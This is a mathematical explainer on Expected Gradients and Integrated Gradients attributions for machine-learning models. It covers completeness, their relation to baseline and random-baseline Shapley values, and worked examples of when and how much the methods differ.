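# Expected Gradients and Integrated Gradients: how the estimates converge and how they relate to Shapley values

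## Background: gradients, baselines and Shapley values

Expected Gradients (EG) is a method for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. It gives each feature of an input (a pixel, a blood-pressure reading, a column in a loan application) a number for that feature's share in the model's output. The model must have gradients, as most neural networks do. EG extends an older method, Integrated Gradients (IG), which explains a prediction by comparing the input with one reference input. EG averages the results of IG over many reference inputs.

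A computer estimates EG from a finite number of random draws, and the estimate converges to the exact EG value as the number of draws grows. For some models, this value equals a Shapley value, which comes from a game theory rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. For others it doesn't, so the common description of EG as a way to approximate Shapley values is only partly right. More draws bring the estimate closer to the exact EG value, but they don't change the difference between that value and the Shapley value.

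### What an attribution is, and why one gradient can mislead

The model $f$ takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ with $d$ features and outputs a single number $f(x)$, such as the score of one class. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define an attribution as a vector of $d$ numbers, the $i$-th of which is the contribution of $x_i$ to the prediction, relative to a baseline input $b$. The baseline represents the absence of the information that the features carry. For an image model, they suggest a black image.

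Linear models are the easiest place to see why an explanation needs a baseline. Take $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d$. A reasonable attribution for feature $i$ is $\beta_i x_i$, but Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) observe in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that this implicitly compares $x_i$ with 0. For a general baseline $b$, the attribution is $\beta_i (x_i - b_i)$, and the $d$ attributions sum to $f(x) - f(b)$. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, treat this difference as the quantity that most additive methods are designed to divide among the features.

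For a model that isn't linear, the natural substitute for the coefficient $\beta_i$ is the partial derivative of $f$ at $x$. The trouble is that a derivative describes the model only in the immediate neighbourhood of $x$. Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-feature example:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x).$$

This function rises with slope 1 from $f(0) = 0$ to $f(1) = 1$ and is flat from there on. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2. The output increases by 1 between them, and there is only one feature, so its attribution should be 1. But the slope at $x = 2$ is zero, so the gradient method gives the feature an attribution of zero. This problem is called saturation. The output has stopped increasing by the time the input reaches 2, so the gradient there doesn't reflect the earlier increase. Using the slope at the baseline doesn't help either, because slope 1 times a change of 2 gives an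 attribution of 2, twice the change in output.

### Integrated Gradients

The repair is to use the slope along the whole way from $b$ to $x$. Let $\alpha$ run from 0 to 1, so that the point $b + \alpha(x - b)$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. IG multiplies the change in feature $i$ by the average partial derivative along that line:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, b) = (x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b + \alpha(x - b)\big)\, d\alpha.$$

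In the saturating example, the point on the line is $2\alpha$. The slope is 1 while $\alpha < 1/2$ and 0 afterwards, so its average is $1/2$. Multiplying this by the input change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in output.

That match is an instance of a general property, completeness: the IG attributions of all features sum to $f(x) - f(b)$. The proof takes three lines. Look at the model only along the line and set $u(\alpha) = f(b + \alpha(x - b))$, a function of one variable. By the chain rule,

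$$u'(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^d (x_i - b_i)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b + \alpha(x - b)\big).$$

Integrate both sides over $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. On the right, the integral of each term is $\mathrm{IG}_i(x, b)$. On the left, the fundamental theorem of calculus gives $u(1) - u(0)$, and so

$$\sum_{i=1}^d \mathrm{IG}_i(x, b) = f(x) - f(b).$$

The proof as written requires $f$ to be continuously differentiable. Sundararajan and colleagues state the result for functions differentiable almost everywhere, and it holds for the example with a corner at $x = 1$.

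Completeness holds for any smooth path from $b$ to $x$, so the attributions always have the same total, but the split between features can change a great deal. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, moving $x_1$ first and $x_2$ second gives feature 1 nothing and feature 2 the whole change, because the output stays at zero until $x_2$ starts to move. In the opposite order, feature 1 gets everything. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the straight line because it preserves symmetry. If two features play interchangeable roles in the model, and have the same value as each other in the input and in the baseline, they should receive equal attributions. They also claim that IG is the only method with the properties they list. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) record counterexamples to this claim in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution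 Method*, and prove uniqueness from other sets of conditions.

### The Shapley value and baseline Shapley

Another way to deal with the dependence on order is to average over all orders, which is what the Shapley value does. It belongs to cooperative game theory. A game has a set of players $\{1, \dots, d\}$ and a function $v$ that gives a value $v(S)$ to every subset $S$ of them. Chen and colleagues picture a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees came to work, and ask how to pay each employee. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

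$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$, the gain when $i$ joins the players in $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the players join one at a time in a random order. Of the $d!$ possible orders, $|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!$ satisfy this, because the members of $S$ can arrive in $|S|!$ ways and the players after $i$ in $(d - |S| - 1)!$ ways. The Shapley value is therefore the average marginal contribution of $i$ over all orders. Within any single order, the players' gains telescope to the value of the full group minus the value of the empty one, so the Shapley values also sum to this difference.

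A model is not a game. It takes a complete input vector, and there is no such thing as running it on features 1 and 3 alone. Someone has to decide what the model receives in place of an absent feature. The simplest decision is to use the baseline, and Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call the result baseline Shapley. The game is

$$v_b(S) = f(x_S;\, b_{\bar S}),$$

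where features in $S$ take their values from $x$ and all others take theirs from $b$. Write $\mathrm{BS}_i(x, b)$ for the Shapley value of feature $i$ in this game.

As an example, let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, with input $x = (3, 4)$ and baseline $b = (1, 2)$. The output rises from 2 at the baseline to 12 at the input, leaving 10 to divide between the two features. The features can change from their baseline values to their input values in two orders.

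| Order of joining | Outputs along the way | Gain from feature 1 | Gain from feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 2, 6, 12 | 4 | 6 |
| 2, then 1 | 2, 4, 12 | 8 | 2 |
| Average | | 6 | 4 |

Baseline Shapley gives 6 to feature 1 and 4 to feature 2. For any input $x$ and baseline $b$, feature 1 adds $(x_1 - b_1) b_2$ when it joins first and $(x_1 - b_1) x_2$ when it joins second, which averages to $(x_1 - b_1)(x_2 + b_2)/2$.

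Now IG for the same product. The partial derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which along the line equals $b_2 + \alpha(x_2 - b_2)$. Its average over $\alpha$ is the midpoint $(x_2 + b_2)/2$, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_1(x, b) = (x_1 - b_1)\,\frac{x_2 + b_2}{2}.$$

This is the same expression, so it gives the same 6 and 4. IG and baseline Shapley agree here because of the form of the function, and they can differ for other functions.

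The points $b$ and $x$ are opposite corners of a box in feature space. Changing the features from their values in $b$ to their values in $x$, one at a time in a particular order, traces a path along the edges of the box. For a differentiable $f$, the gain on each edge is the integral of the gradient along that edge. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) shows that baseline Shapley averages path integrals over all $d!$ edge routes, while IG integrates once, along the diagonal. Baseline Shapley therefore depends only on the values of $f$ at the $2^d$ corners, as *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) points out, whereas IG depends only on the gradient along the diagonal.

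An exact Shapley calculation uses $d\,2^{d-1}$ marginal contributions, which is infeasible for more than a few dozen features unless the model has special structure. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, where $d$ is 10,000, Sundararajan and colleagues note that evaluating a single ordering of the features takes 10,000 calls to the network. They estimate that IG needs 20 to 300 gradient calls for all features together. Much of the interest in using gradient methods in place of Shapley values comes from this difference in computation.

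### From one baseline to many: Expected Gradients

Both IG and baseline Shapley need a baseline, and a single one can be awkward. If the baseline is a black image, then $x_i - b_i$ is zero for every black pixel in the input, and IG gives these pixels nothing however much the model relies on them. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, proposed averaging over a distribution $D$ of baselines, in practice the training data:

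$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{b \sim D}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x, b)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{b \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - b_i)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b + \alpha(x - b)\big)\right].$$

The expression on the right follows from the middle one because an integral over $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 is the mean over an $\alpha$ uniform on that interval. Estimating the double expectation takes much less computation than evaluating the middle expression directly, which requires a separate numerical integration for each baseline. The estimate is made by drawing a baseline $b$ from $D$ and a position $\alpha$ from $U(0,1)$, computing the quantity in the square brackets, and averaging over $N$ such draws. Each draw requires one gradient evaluation, which covers all $d$ features.

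Erion and colleagues used the double expectation to train models with a penalty on the attributions, for instance to make neighbouring pixels receive similar attributions. This requires recomputing the attributions at every training step, and they cite earlier work in which training with IG took up to 30 times as long as ordinary training. With the double expectation, they found that one draw per training example in each step was enough to shape the attributions, because the averaging happens across many steps. This finding about training gives no reason to think that one draw, or a handful, yields an accurate attribution for a single prediction.

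The saturating function shows that a single draw can be far from the EG value. Suppose the input is still 2 and $D$ puts probability one half on each of the baselines 0 and 1. IG is 1 from baseline 0, as before, and 0 from baseline 1, because the line from 1 to 2 runs entirely over the flat part. The EG value is their mean, $1/2$. A single draw returns 2 if the baseline is 0 and $\alpha$ is below $1/2$, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise, so only the average of many draws approaches $1/2$.

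Completeness carries over from IG, with one change. Sum the definition over the features and move the sum inside the expectation:

$$\sum_{i=1}^d \mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{b \sim D}\left[\sum_{i=1}^d \mathrm{IG}_i(x, b)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{b \sim D}\big[f(x) - f(b)\big] = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{b \sim D}\big[f(b)\big].$$

So EG divides the difference between the output at $x$ and the mean output over the baselines among the features. In the example, the output is 1 and the mean is $1/2$, so the feature receives the remaining $1/2$. Exact EG values add up to this difference, but an estimate from finitely many draws usually doesn't, because each draw samples only one point on a line.

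### Random-baseline Shapley, and the reduction to one baseline

To compare EG with a Shapley value fairly, the Shapley value has to use the same distribution of baselines. Sundararajan and Najmi define random-baseline Shapley by averaging the model output over $D$ inside the game:

$$v_D(S) = \mathbb{E}_{b \sim D}\big[f(x_S;\, b_{\bar S})\big].$$

Present features keep their values from $x$, and absent features take theirs from a random baseline. The Shapley value of feature $i$ in this game is its random-baseline Shapley value, $\mathrm{RBS}_i(x)$.

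This looks like a different construction from EG, which averages finished attributions, but the order of averaging makes no difference. The Shapley formula is a fixed weighted sum of values of $v$, and hence linear in $v$. Since $v_D(S)$ is the mean of $v_b(S)$ for every $S$, the expectation passes through the sum:

$$\mathrm{RBS}_i(x) = \phi_i(v_D) = \phi_i\big(\mathbb{E}_{b \sim D}[v_b]\big) = \mathbb{E}_{b \sim D}\big[\phi_i(v_b)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{b \sim D}\big[\mathrm{BS}_i(x, b)\big].$$

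The product example confirms this. Keep the input $(3, 4)$ and let $D$ assign probability 1/2 to each of the baselines $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 0)$. The attributions are 6 and 4 for the baseline $(1, 2)$. For $(3, 0)$ they are 0 and 12, because feature 1 has the same value in the input and the baseline. The mean attributions are therefore 3 and 8. The averaged game has values $v_D(\varnothing) = 1$, $v_D(\{1\}) = 3$, $v_D(\{2\}) = 8$ and $v_D(\{1,2\}) = 12$. Its Shapley value for feature 1 is the average of $3 - 1$ and $12 - 8$, which is 3, and for feature 2 it is the average of $8 - 1$ and $12 - 3$, which is 8. These sum to 11, which is the output of 12 minus the mean baseline output of 1.

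Computing attributions from the average baseline can give a different result from averaging the attributions over baselines. The average of $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 0)$ is $(2, 1)$, and baseline Shapley from $(2, 1)$ gives attributions of 2.5 and 7.5, which sum to 10. Using the average baseline is exact for linear models, but the product isn't linear.

Now subtract the random-baseline Shapley value from the EG value. Both are means over the same $D$, so

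$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) - \mathrm{RBS}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{b \sim D}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x, b) - \mathrm{BS}_i(x, b)\big].$$

The approximation gap is the difference between EG and random-baseline Shapley. It equals the average difference between IG and baseline Shapley over the baselines in $D$, so it can be studied one baseline at a time. If IG and baseline Shapley agree for every baseline in $D$, then EG equals random-baseline Shapley exactly. If they differ by at most some amount for every baseline, the gap is no larger than that amount. It may well be smaller, because differences of opposite sign cancel in the average. A small gap for EG therefore doesn't imply that IG is close to baseline Shapley for each baseline.

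The reduction depends on which Shapley value one means, and the name SHAP causes confusion here. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP values as the Shapley values of a game in which $v(S)$ is the conditional expectation of the output given that the features in $S$ have the values they have in $x$. These expectations are hard to compute, so Lundberg and Lee simplified them in two stages. They first assumed that the features are independent and drew the absent features without regard to the present ones, which gives the game $v_D$ above when $D$ is the data distribution. They then also assumed that the model is linear and replaced the absent features with their means, which gives the average-baseline shortcut. Chen and colleagues later called the version with random baselines the marginal Shapley value, and noted that others call it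 "interventional".

The version with conditional expectations does not split into one game per baseline, because the distribution of the absent features changes with $S$. It can also give credit to features that the model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi construct a case with $f(x_1, x_2) = x_2^2$ and input $(5, 5)$, in data where nearly all the points are $(1, 1)$ or $(1, 2)$, in equal numbers. Only the input has $x_1 = 5$, so knowing that $x_1 = 5$ also determines $x_2$. The output exceeds its mean by about 22.5, and the conditional version gives each feature half of this. Random-baseline Shapley and EG both give all 22.5 to feature 2, in EG's case because the partial derivative with respect to $x_1$ is zero everywhere. Random-baseline Shapley is the natural counterpart to EG, and claims that EG approximates "SHAP values" make most sense if they refer to this version.

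### History and names

Lloyd Shapley published his value for games with finitely many players in 1953. In 1974 he and Robert Aumann extended it to games where the players form a quantity that can be divided without limit, so no single player matters. Economists adopted this Aumann–Shapley value as a rule for dividing the cost of a project among participants with different demands. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), a paper on explaining models that act on whole functions, includes the result that, for suitably smooth games, Shapley values over finer and finer divisions of the players converge to the Aumann–Shapley value.

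Both lines of work became prominent in machine learning in 2017. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced IG and noted that it corresponds to Aumann–Shapley cost sharing with a model in place of the cost function. Lundberg and Lee unified several existing explanation methods under the Shapley value and named the framework SHAP. The EG preprint, which Lundberg co-wrote, followed in 2019, and the journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. Through IG, EG is an averaged Aumann–Shapley value. The SHAP library's documentation describes the same ancestry, notes that IG values are "a bit different from SHAP values", and presents the sampling of reference values as an adaptation to bring them closer. This sampling gives EG the same baselines as random-baseline Shapley, but EG still uses IG's straight path.

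The method goes by several names. Erion and colleagues call it "expected gradients". Some authors prefer "Expected Integrated Gradients", which is arguably more descriptive because the method averages IG over baselines. "GradientSHAP" or "GradSHAP" is common in software. For example, the manual page for *Expected Gradients* in the R package innsight gives GradSHAP as another name for EG. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, define Gradient SHAP as the double expectation above and add that it is not in general the exact Shapley value. Papers that use GradientSHAP often cite Lundberg and Lee for it, but Erion and colleagues published the double expectation.

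*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) describes GradientSHAP as adding Gaussian noise to the input, a step that changes the attributions and is not part of the definition of EG. The noise comes from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an input, and the common implementations make it optional. The SHAP library controls it with `local_smoothing` (default 0), and Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch models, with `stdevs`, the standard deviation of the noise (default 0.0). With these defaults both libraries estimate plain EG, the SHAP library from 200 draws and Captum from 5.

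With the noise switched on, the estimate has a different limit. The source code of Captum puts the noisy input $x + \varepsilon$ both into the path and into the factor $(x_i - b_i)$, so each draw is an ordinary EG draw for a slightly different input. The average then converges to the mean of $\mathrm{EG}_i(x + \varepsilon)$ over the noise, and the attributions sum to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[f(x + \varepsilon)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{b \sim D}\big[f(b)\big].$$

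For a one-feature model $f(x) = x^2$, GradientSHAP's input noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ adds $\sigma^2$ to the attribution, and more draws do not remove it. Anyone comparing GradientSHAP results with Shapley values should check the noise setting first.

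## When Expected Gradients equals the Shapley value, and how far it can differ

For the product $x_1 x_2$, IG and baseline Shapley give the same attributions for every input and baseline, so EG equals random-baseline Shapley for any distribution $D$. The same is true of a larger family of functions that includes the product. Outside this family, the two methods usually differ, and for smooth models a Taylor expansion gives the size of the difference.

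### Models for which the two agree

A function is multilinear if it is linear in each feature while the others stay fixed. For example, $x_1x_2x_3 + 4x_1x_3$ is multilinear and $x_1x_2^2$ is not. The agreement result covers multilinear functions and anything that acts on one feature at a time:

> Let $f(x) = m(x) + \sum_i g_i(x_i)$, where $m$ is multilinear and each $g_i$ is a continuously differentiable function of one feature. Then $\mathrm{IG}_i(x,b) = \mathrm{BS}_i(x,b)$ for every feature, input and baseline, so $\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathrm{RBS}_i(x)$ for every $D$.

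Baseline Shapley and IG are both linear in the model, so we can prove the result for each part separately. Moving feature $i$ from $b_i$ to $x_i$ changes the sum of the one-feature functions by $g_i(x_i) - g_i(b_i)$, whatever the other features' values, so baseline Shapley gives feature $i$ this amount. IG integrates $g_i'$ from $b_i$ to $x_i$, which gives the same amount.

For the multilinear part, first rescale the box between $b$ and $x$ to a unit cube by setting

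$$F(z) = f\big(b_1 + z_1(x_1 - b_1),\ \dots,\ b_d + z_d(x_d - b_d)\big), \qquad z \in [0,1]^d.$$

The baseline is now the corner $(0,\dots,0)$, the input is $(1,\dots,1)$, and the other corners are the mixed inputs that baseline Shapley uses. By the chain rule, $\mathrm{IG}_i$ is the integral of $\partial F/\partial z_i$ along the diagonal of the cube.

The other ingredient is a construction that the game theorist Guillermo Owen published in 1972, the multilinear extension of a game. Suppose that each player $j$ decides independently whether to join, with probability $z_j$. The expected value of the resulting group is

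$$\bar v(z) = \sum_{S} v(S) \prod_{j \in S} z_j \prod_{j \notin S} (1 - z_j).$$

This function is multilinear, and at the corners of the cube it equals $v$. Its derivative with respect to $z_i$ is the expected gain when player $i$ joins a random group of the others. If every player joins with the same probability $\alpha$, a particular group $S$ of $s$ other players forms with probability $\alpha^s(1-\alpha)^{d-1-s}$. Therefore

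$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \bar v}{\partial z_i}(\alpha,\dots,\alpha)\,d\alpha = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]\int_0^1 \alpha^s(1-\alpha)^{d-1-s}\,d\alpha = \phi_i(v),$$

because the last integral equals $s!\,(d-1-s)!/d!$, the weight in the Shapley formula.

The Shapley value of any game is thus the IG attribution of its multilinear extension. For the baseline game $v_b$, this means that baseline Shapley is the IG attribution of $\bar v_b$, which matches the model $F$ at the corners and interpolates between them linearly in each coordinate. If $f$ is multilinear, then so is $F$, and because corner values completely determine a multilinear function, $F = \bar v_b$ and IG equals baseline Shapley.

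*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a small scene classifier whose score for "study room" is $3x_{\text{book}} + 2x_{\text{desk}}x_{\text{lamp}}x_{\text{book}}$. Each variable is 1 if the object is in the picture and 0 if not. With all three objects present and an empty room as the baseline, Expected Gradients and the Shapley value both give $3 + 2/3$ to the book and $2/3$ each to the desk and the lamp.

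The family includes many statistical models for tabular data. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) lists linear and polynomial regressions without interactions, additive models with smooth components, and any of these with added products of distinct features. It proves the product case directly by expanding the product along the straight line and evaluating the same integral as above.

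Agreement can also occur outside this family, for particular pairs of input and baseline. In *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, Hama, Mase and Art Owen credit Sun and Sundararajan with noting the basic result in 2011, and then extend it. On the unit cube, with baseline $(0,\dots,0)$ and input $(1,\dots,1)$, they take a product $\prod_{j \in U} h(z_j)$ in which the same differentiable function $h$ applies to every feature in a set $U$. Their proof uses the axioms that characterise the Shapley value. Features outside $U$ never matter, so they get zero. Features inside $U$ are interchangeable, so they get equal amounts, and these must add up to the total change. Each therefore gets

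$$\frac{h(1)^{|U|} - h(0)^{|U|}}{|U|}.$$

IG gives each of them $\int_0^1 h'(\alpha)h(\alpha)^{|U|-1}d\alpha$, which is the same number. By additivity, the result also holds for sums of such products, each with its own $U$ and $h$, such as $z_1z_2 + e^{z_1}e^{z_2} + \cos z_1\cos z_2$.

This extension is less useful for EG, because the function $h$ must be the same for all features in the product after rescaling, and the rescaling changes with the baseline. EG averages over many baselines, and most of them will not meet this condition. For $f(x) = x_1^2x_2^2$ and $x = (1,1)$, IG and baseline Shapley both give each feature $1/2$ from the baseline $(0,0)$. From the baseline $(0, 1/2)$, IG gives feature 1 $17/24$, while baseline Shapley gives it $15/24$.

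### How each method divides a monomial

Most models are neither multilinear nor additive. To see what happens to a smooth model in general, write $\Delta_i = x_i - b_i$ and expand $f$ in powers of these differences around the baseline. Each term is a monomial

$$c\,\Delta_1^{k_1}\Delta_2^{k_2}\cdots\Delta_d^{k_d},$$

and because both methods are linear, it is enough to know how they divide one monomial.

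In *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) split the matrix of second derivatives into diagonal and off-diagonal terms. A diagonal term such as $\tfrac12 f_{ii}\Delta_i^2$ involves only one feature, so that feature should get all of it. An off-diagonal term $f_{ij}\Delta_i\Delta_j$ involves two features, so a method needs a rule for dividing it between them. In their 2023 paper, they work out these rules at every order for fourteen methods, including IG, EG and the Shapley value.

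For IG, replace each $\Delta_j$ in the monomial by $\alpha\Delta_j$. The derivative with respect to feature $i$, times $\Delta_i$, is then $k_i\,\alpha^{k-1}$ times the monomial, where $k = k_1 + \dots + k_d$ is the total exponent. Integrating over $\alpha$ gives feature $i$ the share

$$\frac{k_i}{k}.$$

For baseline Shapley, look at the monomial as a game. If any feature with a positive exponent is still at its baseline value, the monomial is zero. Once all of them are present it takes its full value. These features are interchangeable in the game, so if there are $p$ of them, each gets the share

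$$\frac{1}{p}.$$

The exponents don't affect the Shapley shares, because baseline Shapley only ever sets a feature to its baseline value or its input value. Deng and colleagues connect this with the Harsanyi dividend from game theory, which is the part of a group's value that none of its smaller subgroups accounts for. The dividend of $S$ is the sum of all the monomials that involve exactly the features in $S$, and the Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the members of its group. IG's attributions also depend on the individual monomials within each dividend. With baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the functions $x_1x_2$, $x_1x_2^2$ and $x_1^2x_2$ define the same game, so baseline Shapley gives $(1/2, 1/2)$ for all three, while IG gives $(1/2,1/2)$, $(1/3,2/3)$ and $(2/3,1/3)$ respectively.

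Deng and colleagues also judge the methods by three principles: a method should give each feature its own independent effect, divide each interaction only among the features that take part in it, and allocate all of that interaction. IG and the Shapley value both meet all three, so these principles are no reason to prefer one method's shares to the other's.

Sundararajan and Najmi compare the methods on $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(5,1)$. They report attributions to $x_1$ and $x_2$ of 180 and 36 for IG, and 170 and 46 for baseline Shapley. The results differ because IG splits the cross terms $3x_1^2x_2$ and $3x_1x_2^2$ in proportion to the exponents, while baseline Shapley splits them equally.

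| Term | Value at (5, 1) | IG share to feature 1 | Shapley share to feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1^3$ | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| $3x_1^2x_2$ | 75 | 50 | 37.5 |
| $3x_1x_2^2$ | 15 | 5 | 7.5 |
| $x_2^3$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 216 | 180 | 170 |

IG favours feature 1 by 12.5 in one of the two middle terms and feature 2 by 2.5 in the other, which leaves a difference of 10.

### The gap starts at third order

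IG and baseline Shapley divide a monomial differently only if it involves at least two features with unequal exponents. No term up to second order does, since these terms are $\Delta_i$, $\Delta_i^2$ and $\Delta_i\Delta_j$, so the two methods agree for every quadratic function, with any input and baseline. This is also a special case of the agreement result.

At third order, $\Delta_i^3$ and $\Delta_i\Delta_j\Delta_k$ cause no disagreement either. That leaves $\Delta_i^2\Delta_j$, of which IG gives feature $i$ two thirds in place of one half, and $\Delta_i\Delta_j^2$, of which it gives feature $i$ one third in place of one half. Both have the Taylor coefficient $1/2$ times a third derivative. Collecting them for feature $i$ gives

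$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,b) - \mathrm{BS}_i(x,b) = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{j \neq i}\Delta_i\Delta_j\big(\Delta_i f_{iij} - \Delta_j f_{ijj}\big) + \text{terms of order four and above},$$

where the subscripts on $f$ denote partial derivatives at $b$. The leading term depends only on mixed third derivatives, in which one feature appears twice and another once. If $x$ moves halfway towards the baseline, this term falls to an eighth of its size. The attributions themselves typically fall by about half, so relative to them the gap falls to about a quarter.

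The agreement result covers every model with continuous third derivatives for which IG equals baseline Shapley at every input and baseline. For such a model $f$, the leading term of the formula must vanish for all $\Delta$, so $f_{iij} = 0$ for every pair of different features $i$ and $j$. The second derivative $f_{ii}$ therefore depends only on $x_i$. If we subtract from $f$, for each feature $i$, a function of $x_i$ alone with second derivative $f_{ii}$, the remainder is linear in each feature separately. So $f$ is a multilinear function plus a sum of one-feature functions.

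With two features there is an exact formula for the gap. Write $F$ for the rescaled model on the unit square. Baseline Shapley averages the derivative $F_1$ over the bottom and top edges, while IG follows the diagonal:

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 - \mathrm{BS}_1 = \int_0^1 \Big[F_1(z,z) - \tfrac12F_1(z,0) - \tfrac12F_1(z,1)\Big]dz.$$

Replace $F_1(z,z)$ by the value at height $z$ of the straight line between $F_1(z,0)$ and $F_1(z,1)$. The standard error formula for linear interpolation gives an error of $-\tfrac12z(1-z)$ times a value of $F_{122}$. The rest of the integrand is $(z-\tfrac12)\,[F_1(z,1) - F_1(z,0)]$, and integrating it by parts produces $\tfrac12z(1-z)$ times a value of $F_{112}$. Since $\tfrac12z(1-z)$ integrates to $1/12$, the result in the original units is

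$$\mathrm{IG}_1 - \mathrm{BS}_1 = \frac{\Delta_1\Delta_2}{12}\big(\Delta_1\overline{f_{112}} - \Delta_2\overline{f_{122}}\big),$$

where the bars denote weighted averages of the derivatives over the box between $b$ and $x$. This holds at any distance, with no higher-order remainder. An upper limit on the two mixed derivatives in the box therefore gives an upper limit on the gap.

### The example $x_1x_2^2$, worked through

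The simplest function with a gap is $f(x) = x_1x_2^2$. It also appears in Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, who use $x_1 + x_1x_2^2$ to compare ways of measuring interactions. In their table, both methods give the separate term $x_1$ to feature 1. IG then divides the interaction one third to two thirds, and the Shapley value divides it equally. For $x_1x_2^2$ alone, with input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$, the attributions are

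$$\mathrm{IG} = \left(\tfrac13, \tfrac23\right), \qquad \mathrm{BS} = \left(\tfrac12, \tfrac12\right).$$

Feng and colleagues give the closed forms for a general baseline. For feature 1 they are

$$\mathrm{BS}_1 = \tfrac12(x_1-b_1)(x_2^2+b_2^2), \qquad \mathrm{IG}_1 = \tfrac13(x_1-b_1)(x_2^2+x_2b_2+b_2^2).$$

Subtracting the second from the first leaves $(x_1-b_1)(x_2-b_2)^2/6$. At the input $(1,1)$, baseline Shapley therefore exceeds IG on feature 1 by

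$$\frac{(1-b_1)(1-b_2)^2}{6}.$$

By completeness, IG exceeds baseline Shapley on feature 2 by the same amount.

Now let $D$ be the uniform distribution on the unit square. The output at $(1,1)$ is 1 and the mean output over the baselines is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13 = \tfrac16$, so both methods have $5/6$, or $30/36$, to divide. Averaging the closed forms over $b$ gives

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
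|---|---|---|---|
| EG | 11/36 | 19/36 | 30/36 |
| Random-baseline Shapley | 12/36 | 18/36 | 30/36 |

The approximation gap is $-1/36$ for feature 1 and $+1/36$ for feature 2. For feature 1, this is a twelfth of the Shapley value. With the single baseline $(0,0)$, the gap was a third of the Shapley value for that baseline, because $(0,0)$ is the point in the square farthest from the input. As the number of draws grows, the EG estimate for feature 1 converges to $11/36 \approx 0.306$, not to the Shapley value of $12/36 \approx 0.333$.

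Every baseline in this square has $b_1 \le 1$ and $b_2 \le 1$, so the difference between IG and baseline Shapley has the same sign for each one, and the differences don't cancel in the average. With the same uniform $D$, they do cancel when $x_1 = 1/2$, the middle of its range, whatever the value of $x_2$. Baselines to the left and right of $x_1$ then contribute differences of opposite sign, the average of $x_1-b_1$ is zero, and EG equals random-baseline Shapley exactly. For the same model, the gap between the two can therefore be zero for one person's prediction and noticeable for another's.

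The gap can also change which feature looks more important. Suppose we add $0.2x_1$ to the model and again use input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$. Baseline Shapley then gives $0.7$ to feature 1 and $0.5$ to feature 2, while IG gives about $0.53$ and $0.67$, which reverses their order.

### What smoothness does and doesn't guarantee

People sometimes describe EG as an approximation to SHAP values for smooth or differentiable models. If this means that the two agree whenever the model is smooth, it is false, since $x_1x_2^2$ has derivatives of every order. Nor does smoothness put any limit on the gap. Consider

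$$f(x) = A\,x_1x_2(x_2 - x_1),$$

with baseline $(0,0)$, input $(1,1)$ and a positive constant $A$. The output is zero at all four corners of the square, so baseline Shapley gives both features zero. IG gives $-A/3$ to feature 1 and $A/3$ to feature 2. These sum to zero, as completeness requires, but each can be as large as one likes. The constant $A$ enters through the third derivatives.

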